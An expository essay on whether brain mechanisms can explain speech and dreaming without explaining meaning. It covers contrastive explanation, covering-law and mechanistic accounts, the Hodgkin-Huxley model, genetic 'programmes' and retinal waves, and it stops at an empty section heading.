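# Mechanism and Meaning: Whether the Brain's Development of Language and Dreaming Can Be Explained Without Explaining What Words and Dreams Mean

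## The question and the senses of "meaning"

Human brains produce speech and dreams, and neuroscientists can now explain a good deal of how they do it. They usually do so by describing a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for what is being explained. Words and dreams also mean something, at least to the people who have them, and meaning is not an obvious part of any such description. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a full account of the brain would leave nothing more to explain, or would leave out what a word or dream is about and why a particular person said or dreamed it.

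The dispute is hard to judge in general terms, partly because "explain" and "meaning" each have several senses. Two invented cases, one about language and one about dreaming, help to distinguish these senses.

### A word and a dream

An eighteen-month-old girl holds out an empty cup and says "more". Her father pours milk, which is what she wanted.

A student has an exam on Thursday. On Monday night she dreams that she is running along a station platform with a bag that keeps coming open, and the train leaves without her. She wakes up upset and tells her flatmate about it at breakfast.

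Someone curious about either event could ask at least five things.

| | The toddler's "more" | The student's dream |
|---|---|---|
| How can brains do this at all? | How does a brain connect a sound with a use and get the mouth to make it? | How does a sleeping brain produce an experience of a place and of things happening there? |
| How did this brain come to do it? | What did the girl inherit, and what has she heard and practised? | How did the student grow into someone who has such dreams, and what had her brain stored about trains? |
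| Why this word or image and not another? | Why "more", and not "milk" or a scream? | Why a missed train, and not a lost dog? |
| What is it about? | Milk, or more of anything at all? | A train, or the exam? |
| What does it matter to the person? | A drink, and perhaps her father's attention | Her fear of failing, or possibly nothing |

Each row has a different explanandum, or thing to be explained. The rows also differ in generality. The question of how brains can dream at all is about a type, or kind of event, while the question about Monday's missed train is about a token, or particular event. A meteorologist can explain thunderstorms very well without knowing why lightning struck a particular barn.

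The student's dream belongs to a narrow type that researchers know well. *Stuck in a lockdown*, a paper on dreams during the COVID-19 pandemic, lists school or studying and arriving too late among the most common dream themes of Canadian university students. The questionnaire in *Linking psychological need experiences to daily and recurring dreams* includes both failing an examination and arriving too late among its common unpleasant themes. So a psychologist can explain well why students so often dream of being late without explaining why this student did so on Monday.

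### REM sleep and dreaming

During the night, a sleeper alternates between REM and non-REM sleep in cycles of roughly an hour and a half. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the eyes dart under closed lids, the muscles go slack, and electrical recordings from the scalp look much like those of a waking brain. Non-REM sleep ranges from a light stage at sleep onset to a deep stage in which large, slow waves dominate the recording.

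Vivid dreams are common in REM sleep, and for a while researchers took the two to be the same thing. One large early laboratory study got dream reports from 80% of REM awakenings but only 7% of non-REM ones. The psychologist David Foulkes suspected that the wording of the question partly explained the gap, so he asked "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?". Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 studies published since 2000 and found that sleepers could describe an experience after about 83% of awakenings from REM sleep and 60% from non-REM sleep. The wording of the question made no significant difference in these newer studies, but recall was about ten percentage points higher when sleepers were woken by name than when they were woken by an alarm.

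Reports from REM sleep still tend to be longer and more vivid. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, about 75% of the REM reports described something like a continuing story, against 44% of those from the middle stage of non-REM sleep.

REM sleep and dreaming therefore need separate explanations. The review *What about dreams?* cites further evidence from brain injuries. People can still recall dreams after damage to regions that generate REM sleep, and can stop dreaming after forebrain damage that leaves REM sleep intact. Domhoff, in *Dreams Have Psychological Meaning and Cultural Uses, but No Known Adaptive Function*, adds that researchers who woke children under five from REM sleep got a dream report only 20 to 25% of the time. He takes this to show that children acquire the ability to dream gradually. A sceptic could reply that a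 three-year-old may dream but lack the words to say so. On either reading, knowing what switches REM sleep on does not explain why anyone dreams, let alone why the student dreamed of a train.

### Why this rather than that

In the middle row of the table, "Why did she say 'more'?" is several questions in one. Bas van Fraassen (1980) illustrates this in *The Scientific Image* with "Why did Adam eat the apple?", an example he credits to Bengt Hansson. One person may wonder why Adam ate the apple and not some other fruit, while another may wonder why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" answers only the second question. For van Fraassen, the full form of a why-question is "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is the set of alternatives the speaker has in mind. Speakers rarely state X because their listeners can usually guess it.

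The toddler's "more" can be explained in several ways. She says "more" and not *encore* because the people around her speak English. She says "more" and not "milk" perhaps because she has not learned "milk" yet, or because "more" has worked at every meal for a month. She spoke now and not ten minutes ago because her cup was full then. These explanations can all be true, but none can replace another. The English of her household, for example, doesn't explain the timing.

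It is harder to say in general what makes an answer fit its contrast. Hansson proposed that A is a good answer to "Why P in contrast to X?" exactly if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. Van Fraassen objects that, by this test, taking vitamin C explains a patient's recovery from a cold even if the vitamin does nothing. Almost everyone gets over a cold, so given that the patient took vitamin C, recovery is nearly certain and therefore far more probable than failure to recover.

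In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that to explain why one thing happened and not another, we must cite a cause that made the difference, whereas Hansson asked for a probability. In the simplest cases, this cause was present where the effect occurred, and nothing of the same kind was present where it did not. A drought explains why India had a famine this year and not last year, if last year was wet. But if the drought also struck a neighbouring country, it does not explain why India had a famine and its neighbour did not. The difference may instead lie in the Indian government's failure to store grain.

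The student's exam works like the drought. It may well explain why she dreamed of missing a train this week and not in the holidays. But if her flatmate is sitting the same exam and dreamed that night about a swimming pool, the exam cannot explain why the student, and not the flatmate, had the train dream. The explanation might instead be that the student once missed a real train on the way to an interview. Lipton thinks such comparisons usually stand in for one we cannot observe, between the student and herself on the same Monday night without the train dream, which would show what else would have been different about her. Instead, we compare her with another person, or with herself in another week, when the dream did not occur, and look for the difference there.

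A narrow contrast also lets the person answering take a great deal for granted. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses Lipton's example of choosing between two plays. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays may explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre at all. Someone explaining the choice can assume that he went to one of the two. In the same way, "she takes the train to college" may be a fine answer to "Why a train and not a plane?", but anyone who gives it is assuming that she dreamed. A neuroscientist who explains how sleeping brains generate scenes can ignore trains. Some of the quarrel between brain science and the interpretation of dreams probably comes from people who have answered one of these questions and believe they have answered the other.

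Philosophers dispute whether every explanation contains a contrast. In a later paper, Gijsbers concluded that the two camps have no substantial disagreement once we see how contrastive and non-contrastive explanations are related. For the toddler and the student, we need only assume that many why-questions contain a contrast.

Two people can have the same contrast in mind and still want different sorts of answer. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is true, but most of us would find it cheeky, since the father presumably wanted to hear that they were expecting company. If the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, however, the son has told him exactly what he needs. The contrast is between on and off in both cases, but a different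 kind of factor counts as relevant. Similarly, we can explain why the toddler said "more" by tracing the path from her brain to the muscles of her throat and mouth, or by saying that she wanted milk. Van Fraassen treats a person's desires as causes too, part of the same causal net. His example does not show whether a complete account of the physical path would make the explanation by desire unnecessary, and philosophers disagree about this.

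### Four senses of "meaning"

"Meaning" is as ambiguous as "why". In its narrowest sense it is content, or what a word, a thought or a dream image is about. The word "more" is about a further amount of something, and the train in the dream is, on the face of it, about a train. It is a separate and disputed question whether the dream is also about the exam, as a metaphor can be about something it never names.

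People who ask what a dream meant often want to know its personal significance, or how it matters in the dreamer's life. Dreams with the same content can differ in significance. For example, a railway enthusiast and a woman whose brother died on the line could dream of the same train. There is some evidence that people dream about what matters to them. In the diary study *Characteristics of the memory sources of dreams*, participants listed their current concerns, and within a week 70% of participants had dreamed of something related to at least one of them. Work and study made up the largest category of concerns. The 70% figure does not by itself show that the concerns produced the dreams, because participants listed nearly five concerns each and a week of dreams offers many chances for a match.

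A motive is a want, need or concern that moves a person to do, think or dream something, so it has to be at work beforehand. The student's dream could matter a great deal to her at breakfast, when she realises how frightened she is, even if no want of hers helped produce it. Boag (2017), in *On Dreams and Motivation*, reads Sigmund Freud's theory of dreams as claiming that motivation is the key to why someone dreams of one thing while ignoring another.

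Freud himself conflated motive and meaning. In *A General Introduction to Psychoanalysis* he defines the meaning of a mental process as the purpose it serves and its position in a sequence of mental events, and says that "purpose" or "intention" could usually replace "meaning". He was discussing slips of the tongue, which his opponents attributed to tiredness or distraction. Freud compared this explanation to a robbery victim telling the police that loneliness and darkness had taken his watch. The comparison has some force, since tiredness might explain why a speaker slips at midnight rather than noon, but hardly why a particular wrong word came out. It does not show that every slip has a hidden intention.

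A capacity's biological purpose is what it is for, as hearts are for pumping blood. Domhoff holds that dreams have meaning but probably no biological purpose. By "meaning" he means that dreams are coherent and systematically related to other things, such as the dreamer's age, gender, culture and preoccupations. He says that 75 to 100 dreams are enough for a very good psychological portrait of a person. This notion of meaning is looser than content, since a woman's dreams could vary with her age without being about her age.

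Blagrove (2024), in *Does dreaming have a function?*, likewise allows that dreams may depict waking concerns, often metaphorically, without the depiction being of any use to us. The philosopher Owen Flanagan calls dreams "spandrels", a term biologists use for by-products without a function of their own. Blagrove himself proposes that evolution favoured story-like dreams because telling them brings people closer. He had 27 pairs of friends or partners discuss one member's dreams, and the listeners' empathy towards the dreamer rose. He acknowledges that the study did not compare dreams with other kinds of story, so the effect may not be specific to dreams. The student could not learn from either proposal what her dream was about. Similarly, the father could not work out what to pour from the fact that speech is useful to our species.

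### Four answers

Can an account of the brain do without an account of meaning? Philosophers have given four main answers.

- The mechanism is enough. Once we know how the girl's brain got from an empty cup to a spoken word, nothing further needs explaining, and talk of what she meant is at most a convenient shorthand.
- Mechanism explains the capacity, and meaning needs another kind of account. Neuroscience can show how people are able to speak and dream. To grasp what Monday's dream meant to the student, we have to follow how one state of her mind grew intelligibly out of another, which German philosophers called *Verstehen*, or understanding.
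- Meaning itself has a natural, causal explanation. What "more" is about depends on facts such as which situations have prompted the word and what saying it has brought about, and scientists can study these facts like any others.
- Meaning is among the causes. The girl said "more" because she wanted milk and took the word to be a way of getting it, so an account that omits the want and the belief omits part of what made her speak.

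A philosopher can hold both that meaning has a natural explanation and that it is a cause. The two views support each other, because if content consists of natural facts, it is easier to see how it could affect a brain. But accepting one does not commit a philosopher to the other. Someone may be sure that wants and beliefs make people speak, yet doubt that anyone will ever explain wants and beliefs in other terms. And someone who explains the content of "more" by the history of its use still has to explain how past uses can cause a child to say the word now.

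## What a mechanistic explanation is

All four answers depend on how much a mechanism can explain, which depends on what a mechanism is. After about 2000, philosophers of science worked out the definition that most of them now use, in reaction to an older theory that we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature.

### Laws and conditions

The fullest statement of the older theory, the covering-law model, came from the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, takes as his example something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing up. Dewey had lifted some glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, and shrank back inside. Dewey reasoned that cool air trapped in the tumblers had warmed against the glass and expanded, then contracted as the glass cooled.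 Hempel recast this as an argument:

> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ: the particular conditions (the tumblers were hot, they stood upside down, the plate was wet with suds)
>
> L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ: general laws (for example, gases expand when heated at constant pressure)
>
> Therefore E: the event (the bubbles grew and then shrank)

The premises have to be true, E has to follow from them, and the deduction has to fail without the laws. Hempel thought such an argument explains the event because anyone who knew the premises would have expected it. When the laws are only statistical, he accepted premises that make the event highly probable.

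However, we can expect an event for reasons that do not explain it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow. But we can use the same trigonometry to deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. This second deduction satisfies all of Hempel's conditions, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

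The philosopher Wesley Salmon supplied another counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. This is also a sound deduction from something that looks like a law, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. Salmon remarked that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the diagnosis that both deductions fail as explanations because they do not cite causes, since the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height and the pills don't cause Jones's failure to conceive.

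Some critics also doubted that explanations need laws. Michael Scriven pointed out that "my knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill, although it mentions no law. Hempel replied that the speaker tacitly claims that some law connects knocks of this kind with spills of this kind. He compared a causal claim with an unstated law to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, and he regarded historians' narratives as sketches of explanations for much the same reason.

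### Testing for causes

If explanations cite causes, we need a way to tell causes from things that merely accompany them. The philosopher James Woodward proposed that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X, while everything else that influences Y stays the same. Raising a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height, so the height causes the shadow's length and not the reverse. Jones would still not become pregnant if he stopped taking his birth control pills, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

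Hempel considered and rejected the idea that one quantity explains another because we can control the second by setting the first. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing, because its period t depends on its length l and the acceleration of gravity g by the formula t = 2π√(l/g). We say the length explains the period and not the reverse, perhaps because we can set the length at will and so control the period. Hempel objected that we can also set the period at will, by changing the length.

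By Woodward's definition, someone who shortens a pendulum to speed it up has intervened on its length, not its period. Intervening on the period means changing it some other way, for example by taking the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. There it would take nearly five seconds to swing back and forth and would still be 100 centimetres long.

### Two definitions of mechanism

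In biology, the causes of interest usually belong to an organised system. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as neurons or molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending or repelling. If A leads to B and B to C, a complete description names the activity that produces each step. The explanation has a gap wherever that activity is unknown.

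They called a mechanism "regular" if it works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Other philosophers soon offered rival definitions, one of which described a mechanism as a structure that performs a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a later, minimal definition that Stuart Glennan and others adopted to capture what the rivals shared. On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for" it. The mechanism does not have to be regular, have a function, be a machine or sit in one place, and it can involve chance.

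Both omissions matter for dreams. If every mechanism had to serve a function, and Domhoff is right that dreaming has none, then dreaming would have no mechanism, although something in sleeping brains clearly produces it. Requiring regularity would also be a problem, because the events that led to the student's dream of a missed train on Monday night had probably never happened in quite that way before and will not happen again. Under the 2000 definition, we could say the dream had a mechanism only by treating it as an instance of some type, such as dreams about being late. Under the minimal definition, that particular sequence of events is itself a mechanism, provided that organised parts were responsible for the dream.

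The particular mechanism is still hard to discover, because nobody can observe the same Monday night again with one thing changed, and researchers who compare many students on many nights are studying a type rather than this particular case. So we can be confident that Monday's dream had a mechanism but have almost no way to find out what it was.

### Looking back and looking inside

Salmon distinguished two ways of fitting something into the world's causal structure. Suppose a balloon swells in a warm room. An etiological explanation traces the causes that led to the swelling, such as someone turning on the heating. A constitutive explanation describes what the swelling consists in. The molecules inside move faster, strike the rubber harder and push it outwards.

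An etiological explanation can be good even if it names a single cause and no mechanism. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, and did so before anyone could describe how it causes the disease. A constitutive explanation has to describe what inside a thing produces its behaviour. The law that heated gases expand doesn't explain in this sense why a heated gas expands, because it restates the behaviour we wanted to understand.

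The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with our memory for events in our own lives. An etiological explanation covers how children develop this memory, and might include both the growth of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, and the way parents talk to their children. A constitutive explanation covers how people store such memories. The toddler's "more" likewise has a history of inheritance, hearing and practice, and a mechanism that takes her from seeing an empty cup to making a sound within a second or so. A neuroscientist could know a great deal about either and little about the other.

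Most of what a brain does while a person speaks has nothing to do with producing the words. Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for identifying the parts that contribute. Suppose we suspect that a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, helps people name pictures. The patch is a component of naming if it lies inside the person, if some intervention on the patch changes the naming, and if some intervention on the naming changes what the patch does. A researcher might disrupt the patch with a magnetic pulse to see whether people stumble over the names, then have people name pictures in a scanner to see whether the patch becomes more active. Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition, since some real components fail it.

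Critics objected that Craver had stretched Woodward's notion of an intervention too far. If activity in the patch is part of naming, then getting a person to name pictures already involves activating the patch. The naming does not cause that activity, just as a football match does not cause its own kick-off. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich gave the experiments a simpler reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Showing someone a picture changes activity in the patch, and disrupting the patch changes the spoken name. Together, the two results place the patch on the causal path from picture to word, which on this reading makes it a component.

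Even so, the test may be too permissive. Cutting off the brain's blood supply would stop anyone from naming anything, and naming pictures increases blood flow to parts of the brain, but blood flow does not explain how people find the right word. A defender of the test could look for more specific effects, such as a change in which names people produce, not just in whether they can speak.

### Predicting without explaining

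A driver can tell from the temperature gauge that the engine is about to boil over, but the needle does not heat the engine. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) makes the same point about a speedometer, which lets someone with no idea how the car moves make very accurate predictions.

Scientific models can have the same shortcoming. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* mentions Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4). With n = 3, it gives about 6,562 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light there. Describing a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon isn't enough to explain it either. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, as a slide rule does, but most people don't multiply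 that way.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a rule, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. A model in neuroscience explains only if its variables correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and if the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. The driver's rule about the needle does not meet this requirement because the needle does not help heat the engine. Some readers took the requirement to mean that more detail always makes a better explanation. Craver and Kaplan later replied that they had meant only that a constitutive explanation must include some detail about the mechanism.

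Craver insists on this for a practical reason. Following Woodward, he holds that explanations let us answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and so give us more control. He cites experiments in which Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube containing a peanut next to a trap. Three of seven learned to avoid the trap by pushing from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept pushing from that end. They seem to have learned a rule that predicted when they would get the peanut without understanding what the trap did.

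### The nerve impulse

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called nerve impulses, or action potentials. Much of the mechanism behind them is now well understood, including the workings of the sodium channel, which Machamer and colleagues use as their main example.

1. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. Positively charged sodium ions outside tend to move in, but the channels that would admit them are closed.
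2. A stimulus makes the inside less negative. If the change is large enough, it repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped section of each sodium channel. The section turns and the channel opens.
3. Sodium enters, which makes the inside less negative still and opens more channels. The voltage climbs to roughly +50 millivolts.
4. Potassium channels open later. Potassium ions, also positive, flow out, and the voltage drops back.

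Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley knew little of what happens inside the channels when they published their model of the impulse in 1952. Their experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid had shown that the membrane's conductance, or how readily it lets ions through, depends on the voltage across it, and that the sodium and potassium currents can be manipulated separately. The central equation adds up the currents through a patch of membrane:

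> I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

I is the total current, V the voltage and C the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each of the other three terms multiplies a conductance by a driving force. VK is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move, so V − VK is the driving force on potassium. The constant gK is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, and n, which lies between 0 and 1, is the degree to which potassium can pass. Because n is raised to the fourth power, doubling it multiplies the potassium conductance by sixteen. In the sodium term, m rises quickly as the voltage rises and h falls more slowly, so the conductance rises sharply and then declines. The last term is a small leak of other ions. Further equations describe how n, m and h change with voltage and time. When no current is applied from outside, I is zero, and the ion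 currents alone determine how fast the voltage changes.

Hodgkin and Huxley used their model to predict the size and time course of the nerve impulse very accurately. Their success seems to support Hempel's covering-law account of explanation, since laws of physics and particular conditions together entail the event. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver calls it an "apparent dream case" of covering-law explanation, but he denies that the equations alone explained the impulse.

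Craver can appeal to Hodgkin and Huxley themselves. They chose the expressions n⁴ and m³h because these fitted the data and made the calculations manageable. They did suggest a physical interpretation of n⁴, in which potassium crosses the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. If each particle is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, and that quite different equations would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. Craver therefore regards the model as a sketch that became an explanation as researchers discovered how the channels work.

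Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, points out that immediately after the warning, Hodgkin and Huxley called simple changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. He thinks they left out the molecules deliberately, to show how the behaviour of the whole cell results from many small events in its membrane. Later research partly confirmed their idea of four particles. The potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape when it opens, but they twist open a water-filled pore and do not travel across the membrane.

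Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the equation is supposed to explain. It explains why the voltage shoots up and falls back in terms of real currents, and we can use it to calculate the effect of lowering the sodium concentration outside the cell. But it doesn't explain how the membrane admits sodium and then stops, because m and h only describe this behavior. In 1952 they were fitted curves with no known counterparts in the membrane. By Kaplan and Craver's own requirement, then, the model partly explained the impulse before anyone had found the channels. Mechanists still disagree about how to treat such abstract models, as Carrillo and Knuuttila (2023) describe.

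### How much detail, and what kind

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, thinks mechanists have so far established little more than that some explanations show how things work. In the textbook account of how a neuron passes on a signal, chemicals bind to one end of the cell, channels open, an impulse travels along the cell, and the far end releases chemicals. Franklin-Hall constructs three other accounts that also describe organised parts and correctly connect the first step to the last, but that no neuroscientist would accept. One replaces a real intermediate cause with a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding but has no effect. Another divides the neuron into four quarters, each of which changes the next. The third follows every atom. She argues that mechanists have no adequate principle for ruling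 such accounts out.

Mechanists can use Woodward's test to exclude the vibration, because if we damped it and left the binding alone, the neuron would still release its chemicals. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude, because each lies on the causal path and so passes the test for components. Some mechanists require the contents of a part to interact more strongly with each other than with their surroundings. A quarter-neuron probably fails this requirement, since ions and voltage changes cross its arbitrary boundary as easily as they move on either side of it.

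Machamer and colleagues argue that a mechanistic explanation needn't go down to atoms, because each field stops at the level it finds unproblematic. For neurobiologists in 1999, that was usually molecules and ions. Craver and Kaplan add that a complete description would include everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else, and that how much of it we need depends on our purposes. This is sensible, but it partly concedes Franklin-Hall's point, because we can't tell where to stop describing a neuron without knowing what someone wants explained.

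Another group of critics think that some explanations in neuroscience work because they leave the mechanism out. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* surveys several of them. Mazviita Chirimuuta points to neural circuits whose arrangement scientists explain by its efficiency. The arrangement is a good way to carry information without redundancy, whatever mechanism implements it. Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* analyses a mathematical model that explains why neurons with very different molecular make-ups start firing in the same way. Listing each neuron's molecules would not help, because the explanation has to show that the molecular differences don't matter.

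Kaplan and Craver reply that an abstract model still describes features of a mechanism, only fewer of them. This seems right for a model of one neuron, but it is less convincing as an answer to Ross, who asks about a pattern shared by many different mechanisms. A mechanist might do better to accept that this pattern needs its own explanation. Efficiency raises a further difficulty, because a circuit's advantages can explain why its arrangement is a good one but not how it came about. That also requires an etiological explanation, for instance one based on natural selection. Michael Silberstein argues more broadly that large brain networks do not divide into localised parts with separate jobs, and that if mechanists stretch their definition to cover such networks, it is no longer clear what distinguishes a mechanism from any other causal system.

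Van Bree complains that cognitive neuroscientists use "neural mechanism" inconsistently. They apply it to things as small as neurotransmitters and as large as brain regions, and to complicated interactions as well as fixed sequences. Some use it for a mere correlation, while others reserve it for a proven cause. The factor it refers to may have a tiny effect or account for most of the variation.

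Van Bree uses research on language to show what a causal pathway leaves out. Suppose scientists find four brain regions whose activity goes with processing speech sounds, words, grammar and concepts, respectively. They find that stimulating each region disrupts its own kind of processing, and they work out the order in which the regions become active. Van Bree would say they have found a causal pathway but not a mechanism, because a mechanism requires both the rules of the process and the physical parts that carry them out, and they still cannot say how the neurons in any one region turn its input into its output. Someone using the minimal definition could call the pathway a sketch of a mechanism. Either way, a report that researchers have found "the mechanism" of some mental ability can mean much less than it seems to.

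### The mechanism of what?

Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a truism philosophers sometimes call Glennan's law. What belongs to a mechanism therefore depends on which phenomenon we choose to explain and how we describe it.

The mechanism that produced the toddler's sound when she held out her cup consists of her lungs, throat and lips and the brain circuits that drove them, and a scientist could describe it without mentioning milk. But suppose we want to explain why she asked for more milk. She could have made the same sound while practising the word in her cot, and a parrot could make something close to it. The sound at the table is a request because it is about something she wants. The request we want to explain therefore already involves content and a motive, and we could know everything about how her throat produced the sound without knowing why it was a request.

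The nerve impulse raises no such problem, because a voltage isn't about anything. In cognitive neuroscience, van Bree treats the phenomenon as a computation, or a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and the mechanism explains how the brain carries it out. It is disputable whether a rule that maps empty cups to the word "more" amounts to asking for anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that reasons and inferences are not mechanisms. Mechanisms make reasoning possible, but one thought is a reason for another because of a logical relation between them, not merely because one causes the other. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many mechanists hope to fit explanations by goals and intentions into a broadly causal picture, while others think such explanations also show how a person's states make rational sense together. A mechanist who describes the student's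 dream as a dream about failing, rather than just as a series of images, has to find what makes it about failing as well as the parts that produce the images. No definition of mechanism settles whether parts and their activities are enough to explain what the dream is about.

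## What "developmental programme" means

A brain mechanism can explain how seeing an empty cup leads a toddler to say "more". An etiological explanation of her ability must also cover how she came to have such a brain. Biologists often describe the inherited part of that history as a developmental programme, a set of instructions by which an organism builds itself. Instructions ordinarily mean something, so the phrase may misdescribe what genes do. If it is accurate, an explanation of speech or dreaming that relies on it may take meaning for granted.

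### A metaphor from 1961

Two articles introduced the idea in 1961. In one, the French molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a gut bacterium makes lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose is present. A regulatory protein attaches to the DNA and switches off the genes for these enzymes. Lactose changes the protein's shape, so it detaches and the genes switch on. Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains plans for individual proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means to control its execution". They suggested that similar controls might explain how the cells of an embryo become different despite having the same genes.

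In the other article, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to show that biologists could legitimately talk about purpose. Embryos develop as if they were aiming at the adult form, and birds fly south as if they knew that winter was coming. Mayr argued that this is no more mysterious than a programmed computer acting purposefully, because natural selection has programmed organisms.

Peluffo (2015) notes in *The “Genetic Program”* that neither article contains the exact words "genetic program". Jacob and Monod may have been thinking of a schedule, like the programme of a conference, and not of a computer. But in 1979 Jacob told a French television interviewer that the 46 chromosomes of a human embryo contain the instructions for making a child, in a computer language that nobody yet understood. He said the programme ensures that two humans have a human child and not an elephant, but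 he did not believe that it settles anyone's intellectual qualities. He compared dividing those qualities into nature and nurture to asking how much of Romeo's love for Juliet came from each.

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024), following the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, distinguishes two meanings of "developmental programme". It can mean the regular series of steps by which embryos of a species develop, which is the thing to be explained. Or it can mean something in the genes that produces those steps, which would be an explanation. Someone who says that children walk at about one because walking is in their developmental programme may only be repeating that children walk at about one.

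### How a brain gets built

Genes switch other genes on and off in embryos too, in long chains. *The Concept of Information in Biology* (Maynard Smith, 2000) describes an experiment on one gene near the start of such a chain. Mice with a damaged version of this gene develop without eyes. When researchers put the normal mouse gene into fruit flies and activated it in a developing leg, the leg grew a fly's compound eye, not a mouse's eye. So the gene starts whatever eye-building the surrounding cells are equipped to do, rather than containing a description of an eye.

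Young neurons then move to their places. Many cortical neurons form deep inside the brain and climb outwards along fibres that other cells stretch towards the surface. Each neuron grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals, and the tip of the axon advances towards some chemicals and away from others. For example, one chemical repels axons from some parts of the retina more strongly than axons from others. Its concentration rises from one end of their target to the other, so the axons stop at different points and form a rough map of the retina. The embryo also makes more connections than the adult will keep, and which survive depends partly on how active they are.

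### Waves in the retina

Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth, but their retinas are active long before that. Roughly once a minute, a burst of nerve impulses starts in the retina and spreads in a wave across the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* distinguishes three stages. Before birth, the waves depend partly on direct electrical connections between cells. In the first ten days after birth, they come from a network of cells that release the chemical acetylcholine. From about the tenth day, they start in the bipolar cells, which later pass on signals from the eye's light receptors.

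Axons from both eyes grow into a relay station in the middle of the brain, where at first they overlap. Over the next two weeks they separate into two zones, one for each eye. When researchers disrupt retinal waves with drugs or by altering genes, this separation fails, as Feller (2009) reports in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*.

The usual explanation is competition. Suppose a cell in the relay station has weak connections from both eyes. A wave in the left eye makes many neighbouring ganglion cells fire at nearly the same time, and together they make the relay cell fire. Active connections then grow stronger and inactive ones weaken. The right eye's connections were probably inactive, since each eye produces its waves independently. An eye whose connections become slightly stronger therefore tends to strengthen them further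 with each wave, until the other eye's axons withdraw.

Experimenters have altered the waves without abolishing them, to test whether the waves help sort the axons or merely keep the neurons healthy while something else does the sorting. In the mouse studies that *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reviews, sorting went wrong when fairly normal waves came less often, and also when waves came at the normal rate but covered a smaller area. These results might show only that sorting needs a certain total amount of activity, but timing also seems to matter. When researchers used light to make both eyes fire in step, sorting suffered, although neither eye had fallen silent. We would expect this if the eyes compete, because an eye gains an advantage only by firing when the other does not.

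The waves also change in a way that fits their apparent functions. According to *Following the ontogeny of retinal waves*, waves in a mouse's first week are large and infrequent, so most of one retina fires together, which helps to separate inputs from the two eyes. Later waves are smaller and denser, and link the activity of only nearby cells, as refining the map requires.

Genes help to build a retina that produces waves, and these waves, which take a different course each time, help to connect axons to relay cells. No gene specifies which axon should connect to which relay cell.

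### The arithmetic of a blueprint

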